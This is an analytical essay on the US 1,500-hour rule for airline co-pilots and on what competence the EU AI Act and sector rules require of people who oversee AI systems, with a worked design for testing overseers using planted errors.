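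Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat and former Army pilot, credits real-world flight training with saving her life when a rocket-propelled grenade hit her helicopter in Iraq, as Harrison (2023) reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Her experience supports rigorous training at least as well as it supports the 1,500-hour requirement. The Army trained her, and the FAA halves the required hours for military pilots because it values that training.

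Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, also argues in *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe* that passengers do not deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner". This is a fair concern about a first officer with 250 hours. But even a new first officer with 5,000 hours finishes training on passenger flights. The rule ensures that new first officers have flown more by then. It also shifts some of the risk of inexperience to other people, since many pilots build their hours by teaching beginners in light aircraft.

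The families have no commercial interest in the rule, and their campaign did much to get it passed. Their loss gives them good reason to want safer airlines, but no special knowledge of which measure would have prevented the crash. Their allies sometimes overstate the link between the crash and inexperience. Schumer (2025), a letter from the Senate's Democratic leader to the transportation secretary, says the NTSB's report listed 46 contributing factors, "many directly related to piloting experience". The NTSB named four contributing factors, none of which was a lack of flight hours.

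ALPA's members gain when qualified pilots are scarce, because airlines have to pay more to hire and keep them. The union may still be sincere. Perkinson notes that it lobbied for stricter qualifications long before the Buffalo crash, although it had the same financial interest then.

### The argument for structured training

The regional airlines accept most of the 2013 rule but object to the 1,500 hours. In *Statement of Faye Malarkey Black*, Black (2015) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Regional Airline Association that they supported the type rating, the 50 hours in multi-engine airplanes and the training for high altitude and severe weather. The airlines used to hire pilots at or soon after graduation from aviation programmes. Now most graduates spend a year or more building hours, perhaps by spraying crops or patrolling pipelines, without the instruments, bad weather or crew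 they will encounter at an airline. Black agreed that teaching is useful experience, but argued that after many hundreds of hours an instructor is mostly repeating the same flight.

This fits the evidence that cognitive flying skills fade without practice and that recent graduates did better in airline training. Black's anecdotes are weaker evidence. One airline wanted 800 pilots, attracted 2,700 applicants and found only 400 who met its standards. At another, no new first officer completed training for three months. We do not know how many pilots started training in those three months, and an airline that pays badly will attract weak applicants whatever the law requires.

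Black also linked the rule to a shortage of new pilots, noting that the FAA issued 28% fewer new commercial certificates in 2013 than in 2009. But the rule only took effect in August 2013. Although some students may have given up early because they knew it was coming, the number of new certificates had been falling since at least 1990, so the rule cannot have started the decline.

Like the union, the airlines have a clear financial interest in the rule. In 2009 regional first officers started at about $21 an hour, according to The Air Current, and airlines could pay so little because they had plenty of low-hour applicants. ALPA says the airlines' real motive for changing the rule is to cut costs.

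Federal lobbying reports do not show how much either side has spent on this dispute. Organisations have to disclose their total spending each quarter and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each issue.

### How the number survived

ALPA co-chaired the FAA's 2010 advisory committee, whose final report, according to Perkinson, affirmed the merit of an hours minimum. By then Congress had written 1,500 hours into law, so the committee could influence only the details and the exceptions, not the number of hours. AviTrader's *ALPA hails new qualification standards for airline copilots* (2013) reports that when the FAA published the rule that year, ALPA's president told members the union had been "instrumental" in developing it, partly through the committee.

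According to the Allied Pilots Association, the pilots' union at American Airlines, airlines tried to weaken the requirement through the 2018 law that renewed the FAA's powers, but Congress refused.

In 2022 Republic Airways, a large regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy become first officers with 750 hours, as military pilots can, arguing that its course resembled military training. Randy Babbitt, a former ALPA president who had taken over the FAA four months after the Buffalo crash, supported the request. He told the agency that a structured course with simulators and crew training would teach pilots more than hundreds of unsupervised hours in a single-engine airplane. ALPA replied that there was no pilot shortage. It counted nearly 52,000 new airline transport pilots between mid-2013 and 2021, a period in which the industry hired 30,000.

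The FAA rejected the request that September. According to *Duckworth Announces Opposition to Bryan Bedford's Nomination to be FAA Administrator*, a statement from the senator's office, the agency found that the plan did not provide an equivalent level of safety. Republic would have struggled to prove otherwise, because no US airline could hire civilian graduates with 750 hours and see how they performed. Its best evidence would have come from graduates with 1,000 hours, or from airlines abroad.

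In 2023 members of both houses of Congress proposed changes to the rule. A House bill would have let pilots earn 10% of their 1,500 hours in an advanced simulator, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *House Gives Overwhelming, Bipartisan Support to FAA Bill*. Sam Graves, a commercial pilot who helped negotiate the provision, gave the example of a simulator that imitates a twin-engine jet in turbulent weather at night. Nick Langworthy, a Republican whose New York district includes suburbs of Buffalo, proposed removing the provision. The House agreed by 243 votes to 191, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 3935* (2023).

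In the Senate, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent, wanted to allow up to 250 hours of credit for structured training at airlines. Mark reports in *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1,500-hour Pilot Rule* that Thune called this a "narrow revision" that would make it easier for regional airlines to hire. ALPA and several Democrats said it would weaken the safety standard.

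The law passed in May 2024 allowed no new credit. It told the FAA to set requirements by that November for an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines could give extra training to pilots who want a restricted certificate. The Allied Pilots Association had called the name "dangerous and disingenuous" when it was attached to an amendment the union believed would reduce safety. In August 2024, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training made recommendations that also kept the existing requirements, which ALPA (2024) welcomed.

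The FAA published the requirements on July 31, 2026, 20 months after its deadline. In April it still had no timetable for issuing them. FAA's *Enhanced Qualification Program* (2026) describes a voluntary course in five phases, which begins with an assessment of the pilot and ends with training in the airline's own procedures. Instructors need training in how pilots monitor a flight, and they should practise grading the same recorded performances so that they apply the same standard.

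The new course is much closer to a first officer's job than a few hundred more hours in a light aircraft, but airlines have little reason to offer it. They get no regulatory benefit from certification, and they must still put graduates through all of their normal initial training, including any tasks the graduates have already covered. The pilots also need as many hours as before. The FAA does say that airlines whose training is already under its Advanced Qualification Program, an older scheme that lets them design their own training, can request alternatives to the hours requirement and use parts of the new course to support their case. An airline that wants to revive Republic's idea could try this.

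### Charter rules, a new FAA chief and the pilot schools

SkyWest, another large regional airline, avoided the requirement through its subsidiary SkyWest Charter, which flies scheduled passengers in 30-seat jets under the rules for commuter and charter operators. Those rules do not require first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. Perkinson reports that the Department of Transportation approved the plan in 2025. The jet is a Bombardier CRJ200, which usually has 50 seats, so whether its first officer needs 1,500 hours can depend on how many seats the operator has removed. The arrangement makes some sense because fewer people are at risk, but the jet is just as hard to fly with fewer seats.

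Also in 2025, President Trump nominated Bryan Bedford to run the FAA. Bedford had been Republic's chief executive when it made its request. Schumer feared Bedford would use the FAA's power under section 217 to give credit for academic courses, weakening the rule without a vote in Congress. At his confirmation hearing on June 11, Bedford supported structured training but would not commit to keeping the 1,500 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). Duckworth and the families opposed him, but the Senate confirmed him in July.

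In December, Bedford told a Senate committee that he supported the rule combined with structured training. "I've been a supporter of 1,500 hours," he said that year. This may be less of a reversal than it sounds, because a regulator could keep the 1,500-hour standard and still let many more graduates qualify with 750 hours. The rule already has exceptions of this kind.

The latest dispute is about Part 141, the FAA's rules for approved pilot schools. In April 2026 the National Flight Training Alliance, an industry group, published 471 pages of recommendations for rewriting the rules. NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, welcomed the proposed shift from an "hours-based" model to one based on performance. AOPA's *Industry recommendations for Part 141 overhaul released* reports that an association of flight schools warned that some schools might be able to send airlines pilots with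 fewer hours than a restricted certificate now requires. ALPA asked for 60 more days to study the report, and the FAA extended the comment deadline by a month, to May 11.

The FAA received more than 8,000 comments during the wider consultation, according to AVweb's *Part 141 Reform Has Support, But Not a Free Pass*. Most of the industry seemed to want newer rules, but many people worried about letting more schools examine their own students. AOPA argued that regulators should judge a school partly by its "willingness to fail or remediate students". One difficulty with replacing hours with a performance test is that a school that profits from passing students may mark them generously, whereas it would have to falsify a logbook to turn 750 hours into 1,500. The FAA has not yet proposed a rule, and it would have to invite comments again if it did.

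### Pay before and after the pandemic

The best record of pay and supply comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026) uses ALPA's data on 12 regional airlines to track first officers' first-year pay. It also counts everyone under 65 who has an airline transport pilot certificate and is medically fit to fly.

| Year | First-year pay per hour, in 2024 dollars | People qualified to fly for an airline |
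|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $45.47 | 144,557 |
| 2019 | $51.46 | 147,701 |
| 2021 | $51.84 | 144,985 |
| 2022 | $66.30 | 147,934 |
| 2023 | $91.20 | 154,380 |
| 2024 | $92.70 | 158,311 |

The pandemic explains the timing of the 76% rise in pay between 2021 and 2023 much better than the hours rule alone, which had been in force since 2013. In 2020, airlines paid many pilots to retire early. When passengers returned, the larger airlines hired more than 15,000 pilots in two years, many of them from regional airlines. According to figures Ambrosi gave Congress in 2023, 11 of the larger passenger and cargo airlines had about 7,200 more pilots at the end of 2022 than at the end of 2019. They had more than replaced the pilots who left, and their hiring left the regional airlines short of pilots.

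The rule probably made the increase steeper, though. A new commercial pilot with 250 hours who teaches for 70 hours a month needs about 18 months to reach 1,500. Before 2013, regional airlines had recruited pilots who had just qualified, but when they needed more first officers in 2022, they had to compete for pilots who already had the hours. In June 2022, American Airlines' subsidiaries Envoy and Piedmont announced starting pay of $90 an hour.

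Captains were even harder to find. GAO's interviewees said regional airlines could still hire some first officers who had reached the required hours at flight schools, but larger airlines were hiring away captains almost as soon as they were promoted. The 2013 rule made this worse by requiring new captains to have 1,000 hours in airline operations. Before 2013, a pilot could in principle join an airline with a commercial certificate and 250 hours, then become a captain at 1,500. Now a pilot who joins with 1,500 hours has to wait until about 2,500.

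ALPA calls the pilot shortage "fake", and the table partly supports the union. Slightly more people were qualified in 2022 than in 2019, although the count includes people who were flying for the military, working abroad or doing other jobs. Airlines could not find enough pilots at the pay they had been offering. Higher pay helped, but slowly, because new pilots need years of training, and airlines cut flights in the meantime.

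Supply has since recovered. The FAA issued 9,513 new airline transport pilot certificates in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2017, and enrolment at 31 college flight programmes rose by 67% over the same period. Demand also fell. Nine of the larger airlines hired about 22,600 pilots in 2022 and 2023 but only about 4,000 in 2024, partly because new aircraft arrived late. In 2025 airlines told GAO that a lack of pilots no longer limited their schedules. About 3,000 working pilots a year will reach the compulsory retirement age of 65 between 2025 and 2029, so another shortage is possible if hiring picks up.

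The rule's earlier effect on pay is harder to judge. The 2009 starting rate of $21 is worth about $31 in 2024 dollars, so pay had risen by nearly half by 2017. The rule may have contributed, but so may retirements. Congress raised the retirement age from 60 to 65 in December 2007, which delayed most retirements until the end of 2012, just before the rule took effect.

### Small airports and the roads

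Regional airlines say small towns have lost their flights because of the rule. One large airline told GAO it had withdrawn regional service from 29 airports in 2022, at the height of the shortage. But small airports had been losing flights for much longer. Between 2000 and 2018, departures fell by 32% at small hub airports and 47% at even smaller airports, compared with 7% at large hubs. GAO lists the pilot rules as one of five causes but does not estimate how much each contributed. The other four are higher operating costs, shrinking local populations, airlines' move to larger jets and travellers who choose to drive.

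If the rule causes an airport to lose its flights, some of its passengers will drive to their destination or to a bigger airport. This could matter for safety, because cars are far more dangerous per mile than airliners. Very roughly one American dies in a car for every 200 million person-miles of car travel. If a million journeys a year each involved an extra 100 miles by car, we would expect about one extra death every two years.

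The four crashes that prompted the rule killed about 115 people in a decade. If the rule prevents a quarter of such deaths, it saves about three lives a year, and about six million longer drives a year would cancel that benefit. That is only about 4% of the 157 million passengers regional airlines carried in 2014. But the rule would have to cause all those extra drives, and GAO's evidence suggests that many travellers switched to cars for other reasons, which then led airlines to cut flights. The road deaths probably reduce whatever benefit the rule has, but nobody can say by how much.

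### Whether scarcity makes pilots safer

The Air Current suggests that the 1,500-hour rule may have improved safety indirectly, by making pilots harder to replace. A pilot who is easy to replace may be afraid to refuse an unsafe flight, and one who earns very little may be unable to afford a proper place to sleep or a day off sick.

Colgan's first officer on flight 3407, for example, told the captain that she had earned less than $16,000 in her first year. She was sniffling and seemed unwell, but if she had called in sick before the trip, she would have had to pay for her own hotel. Another Colgan pilot told the television programme *Frontline* that he had once reported fatigue after several 16-hour days, and that managers had suggested he falsify his duty records so he could fly one last flight. A better bargaining position might have helped him in a way that more flight hours would not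 have.

However, passenger deaths had almost stopped by the time the rule took effect, and most of the pay rise came after 2021. So better pay and more bargaining power cannot have caused most of the improvement, though they may have made pilots somewhat safer. Researchers could test the idea by comparing how often pilots report fatigue or refuse flights at airlines that raised pay at different times.

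A pilot shortage can also make flying less safe. In 2021 and 2022, larger airlines hired captains from regional airlines sooner than usual, which probably left less experienced captains in regional cockpits. A short-staffed airline may press its remaining pilots to fly more. The Air Current adds that money spent on pilots cannot be spent on maintenance or newer aircraft.

New pilots bear much of the cost. Training often costs more than $80,000 to $100,000 on top of ordinary tuition, according to industry groups' estimates in the Aviation Stakeholder Coalition's *Written Comments re Providing Advice and Recommendations*. The requirement favours people whose families can support them, or who will accept years of low pay for an uncertain reward, so airlines lose capable applicants who have better options. ALPA proposes making student loans easier to get, which would widen access but leave new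 pilots in debt. Low-hour pilots often work for small charter and commuter operators, under lighter regulation, and some of these pilots carry passengers. They have as little bargaining power as Colgan's first officers did.

If regulators want pilots to be able to refuse unsafe work, they can support that directly with limits on working hours, paid sick leave and protection for people who report problems. Those measures would also help pilots who don't benefit from a pilot shortage. The same applies to any overseer whose employer loses money when she stops the machine.

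### Why the number is hard to change

Regulators can usually revise a requirement when the evidence changes, but the FAA cannot lower the 1,500 hours on its own because Congress wrote them into the statute. Before it credits a course toward the hours, it must find that the course improves safety more than the full hours would. The evidence is too weak to show this convincingly, or to show that the hours requirement improves safety, so in practice the uncertainty favours keeping the number Congress chose in 2010.

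Members of Congress also have political reasons to keep the rule. If a crash followed a change in the rule, voters would blame the members who had supported the change, even if the pilots' hours had nothing to do with the crash. Hardly anyone would blame them for keeping the rule, since the people who lose out are those who never became pilots and travellers who may not know why their flight was cut. The families of those killed on flight 3407 can also talk about the relatives they lost when they argue for the rule.

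The law is more flexible than the politics, since Section 217 sets no lower limit on the hours a pilot needs after academic credit. A better-designed law might have made the 1,500-hour minimum temporary and required the FAA to replace or renew it after studying pilots who qualified by different routes. Congress could also have paid for a trial in which a few airlines hired graduates with 750 hours and tracked their performance alongside other new first officers. Both Republic and ALPA would then have had evidence to offer in 2022.

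Each side tends to dismiss the other's argument because of its financial interest. The union gains from the rule and the airlines would gain from changing it, but either could still be right about safety. Their interests are a good reason to check their claims, such as the union's count of deaths or the airlines' account of small airports, but they don't show whether a pilot with 750 hours and good training would have noticed the falling speed near Buffalo.

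Statements against self-interest are more informative. The regional airlines support the type rating and the extra training, even though both cost them money. ALPA accepts that good training can replace some of the hours, although this lets more pilots compete for its members' jobs. The two sides still disagree about how many hours training should replace and who may provide the training.

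## Competence standards for AI overseers, tested against the evidence

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum experience for overseers comparable to the 1,500 flight hours the US generally requires of airline pilots. It requires overseers to be competent but leaves standards bodies, AI companies and their customers to work out what that means. Rules for people who supervise driverless cars and drones are often more specific, though not always about the right things. Evidence from pilots, radiologists and reactor operators is good enough to judge both kinds of rule, at least roughly.

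### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 mostly concerns providers, the companies that build or sell AI systems. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4), which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
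- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

The AI Act's list of abilities is a fair description of a good overseer, but legally it is a requirement for the system's design, and nobody has to show that a particular overseer has them. The item on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because people can know about the bias and still show it, as Skitka's students did. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer chooses the overseers and decides how many cases they review in an hour.

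The deployer's main duty, under Article 26(2) in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define any of these terms, and its next paragraph preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help in measuring how well overseers perform.

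The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But two people looking at the same pair of photographs will often be misled by the same resemblance, in which case the second review adds little protection.

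### What the 2026 amendment changed

Many of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU says it postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

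The regulation amends Articles 25 and 27 but leaves Articles 14 and 26, including Article 26(2), unchanged. It does affect who has to comply, and when. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, they apply only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private clinic could keep using an older system for years without any duty under the Act to find a competent overseer for it.

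Machinery has a different gap. The regulation removes machinery from the AI Act's direct application and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The provisions to be carried over include Article 14 but not Article 26. Manufacturers would have to design AI-controlled machines so that people can oversee them, but factories using the machines would have no duty to assign a competent person to do so unless another law imposed one.

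The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and the amendment adds Article 26. This may help, because the guidelines could explain what "necessary competence" means for different uses, and the Commission could revise them far more easily than Congress can revise the 1,500-hour requirement.

The literacy duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, became much softer. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In the official text, they must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The EU argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. In exchange, the Commission must publish practical examples, and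 a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

The weaker literacy duty is a limited loss for oversight. There is little good evidence for general lessons about AI, since the trials of trained doctors had no untrained group for comparison, and Article 26(2) will still cover the people who oversee high-risk systems. But Article 26(2) does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the literacy duty is the only competence requirement in the Act that covers overseers generally, and an organisation can now meet it without its overseers having to reach any particular level of AI literacy.

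### The draft standards and Spain's guide

European standards are voluntary, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on August 7 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until October 7.

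According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it bears more on Article 14 than on how deployers choose overseers. The table of contents DIN has published lists clauses on overload, training material, testing for automation bias and how quickly someone must react. The testing clause is encouraging, since the Act itself requires no test. But the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for sample sizes or pass marks. The only heading on competency requirements for people concerns reviewers of biometric matches.

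A competence requirement could still become binding indirectly. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association that also sells AI consulting, expected the standard to cover what providers write in their instructions for use, including the competence that overseers need. Deployers must follow those instructions, so a provider who wrote that reviewers must pass a certain test would in effect create a qualification rule. It is hard to predict how demanding providers would be, because strict requirements make a system harder to sell but also let the provider blame the customer's staff when something goes wrong.

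The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which reached the public comment stage in November 2025. It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisations. As its title indicates, it is guidance, so a company that ignored its advice on choosing overseers would not be breaking a rule.

The most detailed draft competence standard, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (prEN 18274, 2025), covers people who advise organisations on the ethics of AI, not overseers. Ethicists would show their knowledge through "educational and/or professional qualifications and experience", which are input requirements. They would also have to demonstrate that they can carry out the tasks, but the draft does not set any levels of proficiency. CEN intends it as the basis for a certification scheme. A certificate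 in AI ethics may be useful for an adviser, but it would be poor evidence that someone can spot a missed bleed on a scan. A deployer under pressure to document its overseers' competence might still use one because it is available.

Guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency comes closest to what the experiments support. In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. For example, a doctor overseeing an insulin pump might see an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and would have to recognise it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer then analyses the responses to judge how well people can monitor the system. AESIA also recommends that an evaluation accompany any training, especially when there is a new version of the system. The guide does not suggest how many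 errors to plant or how many a person should catch, and its examples test only whether people notice wrong outputs, not whether they reject correct ones.

Standards committees do most of this work out of public view. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the European drafts, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai as convenors for the oversight draft. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the trade union confederation ETUC, notes that ongoing projects are confidential. It reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies' technical board allowed drafts with a favourable public enquiry to go straight to publication without a formal vote. The board also asked for small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some of the committee's experts were concerned. The European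 Ombudswoman had already opened an inquiry that summer into how the Commission ensures that AI standards are adopted transparently and inclusively.

Hospital staff and benefits officials know things about overseers' daily work that software companies don't, but they are unlikely to pay €105.20 to read a draft and comment on it within two months. The hurry is understandable, since late standards were a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

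### Supervisors of driverless cars, drones and ships

The AI Act applies to cars, aircraft and ships mostly through separate laws for each industry, and some of these laws set more exact requirements for people. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021 if a "technical supervisor" is available. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, it enters a safe state, proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor's approval. The supervisor can also shut the vehicle down, but does not drive it or watch the road continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence.

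The driving licence and the manufacturer's training are easy to justify, but the engineering qualification is harder, because the supervisor's main task is to judge from camera images whether a proposed manoeuvre is safe. The US nuclear regulator dropped a similar plan for senior reactor operators, partly because it lacked evidence that degrees helped. An engineer may understand the vehicle's faults better, but a driving instructor might be just as good at spotting a cyclist behind a van.

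American robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help vehicles that get stuck. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing require a remote operator to have the right class of driving licence and to complete a training programme. The company designs the programme and certifies that its staff have completed it. The AI Act takes a similar approach but does not require a licence.

For drones, the FAA has proposed to move even further from individual qualifications. Under its existing rule for small drones, a remote pilot must pass a written test and take refresher training every 24 months. Its August 2025 proposal, Part 108, would not require an individual pilot certificate for highly automated drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The company would instead appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators and be responsible for training them. The FAA, which enforces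 a 1,500-hour minimum for co-pilots, would thus leave a fleet supervisor's competence largely to the employer. The lower risk explains much of this difference, since a delivery drone has no passengers, but the approach also depends on the drones being as reliable as their makers think.

The question of what experience to require may be most pressing in shipping. The international convention on seafarers' training normally requires a new deck officer to have spent at least 12 months at sea, but it applies to people who serve on board. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, scheduled a non-binding code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026, with a binding one to take effect in 2032. Its working principle is that every ship needs a human master, who may be ashore. If regulators require that person to have sea time, the first remote masters will probably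 be well prepared, but later recruits will have fewer crewed ships on which to earn it. Any experience requirement for overseers has this problem if machines gradually take over the work that provides the experience.

### Six types of requirement compared

| Requirement | AI Act | Draft standards and guidance | Supervisors of vehicles, drones and ships | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
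| Experience | None specified | Some for AI ethicists, no amount set | Usually 12 months at sea for new deck officers | Long practice helps experts resist wrong advice, but few thresholds have good support |
| Credential | None specified | Qualifications for AI ethicists | Technical qualification in Germany; driving licence in Germany and California | Useful for basic knowledge, weak as evidence of catching a machine's errors |
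| Course | "Training", with no content specified | Providers' training material; Spain adds an evaluation | Manufacturer's course in Germany, company's own in California | Mixed; practice with a system's real failures looks most promising |
| Proficiency test | None | European clause on testing for automation bias; Spain's forced errors | Written test for small-drone pilots in the US | Good at finding very weak overseers, modest at predicting how one person will perform |
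| Recency | None | Spain advises extra attention at new releases | Refresher training every 24 months for the same drone pilots | Worth requiring if the rule names the skill |
| Authority | Required | Functions to override, reverse and stop | Power to shut down the vehicle in Germany | Necessary, but no use to someone who has not noticed the error |

The Act's firmest requirement is that overseers have authority, which is sensible because an overseer without it cannot correct anything. But authority helps only with the last of the overseer's four tasks, and the experiments with pilots and radiologists found most of the problems earlier, in monitoring and noticing. None of these experiments compared overseers with and without the power to override a system, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

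The lack of an experience requirement is probably not a serious fault. The mammography experiment is a good reason to prefer very experienced radiologists, but a much weaker reason to exclude everyone below a certain number of years. A threshold would have to be different for each job, and for many of the uses in Annex III, nobody has studied whether experience helps. The ethicists' draft avoids an unsupported threshold by not specifying an amount of experience, but this means six months might satisfy it.

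The German and Spanish versions of the course requirement look better than the bare word "training" because they concern a particular system, but whether the courses work depends on their content. The experiments suggest that a course works better if it lets people experience the system's mistakes than if it mostly shows a vehicle performing well.

The American drone test is called a proficiency test, but it measures knowledge of airspace, weather and regulations. A pilot could pass it without ever having noticed that a drone was off course. The refresher also renews knowledge of the rules without giving practice at the tasks the automation normally does, which is the practice Casner's pilots lacked. Spain's advice to pay special attention at new releases is closer to a useful recency requirement, because it is tied to changes in the job rather than to the calendar.

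### The argument over vague wording

The best defence of the Act's general wording is that the Act covers very different jobs. Langer and colleagues note that someone who oversees an autonomous vehicle may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while someone who reviews hiring or credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning, so a single list of qualifications would not suit both. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, observes that the Commission's proposal did not specify exact qualifications or certifications. He thinks a law for all industries may not be able to do more until standards for effective oversight exist. The European Parliament wanted overseers to be "properly qualified", but that wording also leaves open which qualifications are proper.

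Vague wording also avoids setting a requirement that may prove wrong and be hard to remove. If the EU had written "two years' experience" into Article 26 in 2024, employers, training companies and certified overseers would soon have had reasons to defend the number, much as the pilots' union defends the 1,500-hour requirement.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially if auditors accept explanations that an organisation thinks up afterwards. The uncertainty also hurts honest small businesses, which cannot tell whether they have done enough and may decide not to use AI at all.

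A hospital inspector could easily enforce the duty against an overseer with no training, but would find it much harder if every radiologist had watched a one-hour video. The hospital could produce attendance records, and the inspector has no standard for judging the video inadequate. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can see only the procedure, such as who received training, and that this is a poor guide to whether people can override a system when they should. Bauer has an interest in the problem because he runs a compliance consultancy, but his point is consistent with the evidence. He cites a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which their training certificates would not have revealed.

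The duty is therefore enforceable, but only in the worst cases. It would cover more cases if deployers had to measure and record how often their overseers caught errors. Hospitals and banks could have the same obligation, even though the errors and the acceptable rates would differ. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by testing overseers when a checklist does not give a clear answer. Testing only in those cases would save money, but overseers with automation bias can look good on a checklist, so an unclear answer may not be the right trigger.

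### A test with planted errors

Suppose a hospital tests an overseer on 400 outputs from its software, 380 of them correct and 20 containing planted errors. She reviews them all and passes if she catches at least 17 of the errors. If she catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of catching exactly *k* is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from 20. Her chance of passing is the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 17, 18, 19 and 20. The same method works for a longer test with the same 85% pass mark, 51 out of 60.

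| True detection rate | Passes with 17 of 20 | Passes with 51 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 93% |
| 80% | 41% | 21% |
| 70% | 11% | 0.6% |

Even the short test distinguishes strong overseers from weak ones fairly well, though 13% of those who catch 90% of errors would unfairly fail. Allowing retakes helps them, but it also helps weak overseers. Someone who catches 70% of errors has about a 29% chance of passing the short test at least once in three attempts. A register of overseers should therefore record failures as well as the final pass, so employers can see a history like the Colgan captain's.

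The longer test nearly eliminates the weak overseer's chance of passing, but at one minute per output, its 1,200 outputs take 20 hours to review, compared with almost seven hours for 400. Mixing the planted errors into ordinary cases, as airports do with images of weapons, would make the test more realistic and could let a hospital spread the work over several months.

AESIA advises against planting errors in live operation because they could lead to real mistakes. With scans, the software could withdraw the false result before anyone treats the patient, much as airport machines withdraw fictional threats. But planting errors would be reckless with an insulin pump that acts within seconds.

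The hospital also needs to limit wrong rejections, because an overseer who rejected all 400 outputs would score 20 out of 20 on detection. It could, for example, allow no more than 30 wrong rejections among the 380 correct outputs. Someone with a false alarm rate of 5% would meet that limit more than 99% of the time, and someone with a rate of 10% would meet it only about 10% of the time. The right limit depends on what happens after a rejection. If a colleague reviews the rejected output, 30 false alarms may take up a few hours. If the overseer's own answer becomes final, the limit should be lower, because her false alarms can become new errors.

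A pass also goes out of date when the software changes. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of one kind of error and 50% of another. If nine-tenths of the system's errors are of the first kind, she catches about 90% overall. An update might fix most of those, so that three-quarters of the remaining errors are of the second kind. Her overall detection rate would then fall to about 61%, although her skill is the same and the system is better. To detect the drop, the hospital would need new planted errors drawn from the new version's real mistakes. Langer and colleagues list updates and changes of staff as possible triggers for testing again, but neither they nor AESIA proposes an interval. Some providers update their systems every few weeks, which is too often for a full test each time. A short test after each update and a long one every year might be feasible.

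The hardest part is finding realistic errors to plant. A deployer knows only about the mistakes that someone caught, which are likely to be the easier ones, so a test built from them would overstate people's ability to catch errors. To find the harder ones, the hospital would have to compare the software's outputs with what later happened to patients, as researchers did with the sepsis model. The calculation also assumes that a person's chance of catching one error doesn't depend on whether they caught another. If several planted errors are of the same kind, people will tend to catch all of them or none, and the results will be less reliable than the table suggests.

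### When the system is an AI agent

Competence standards assume that a qualified person could oversee the system. Some people doubt that anyone can oversee an AI agent, which carries out long tasks by itself using other software. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act's oversight duties look ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without humans.

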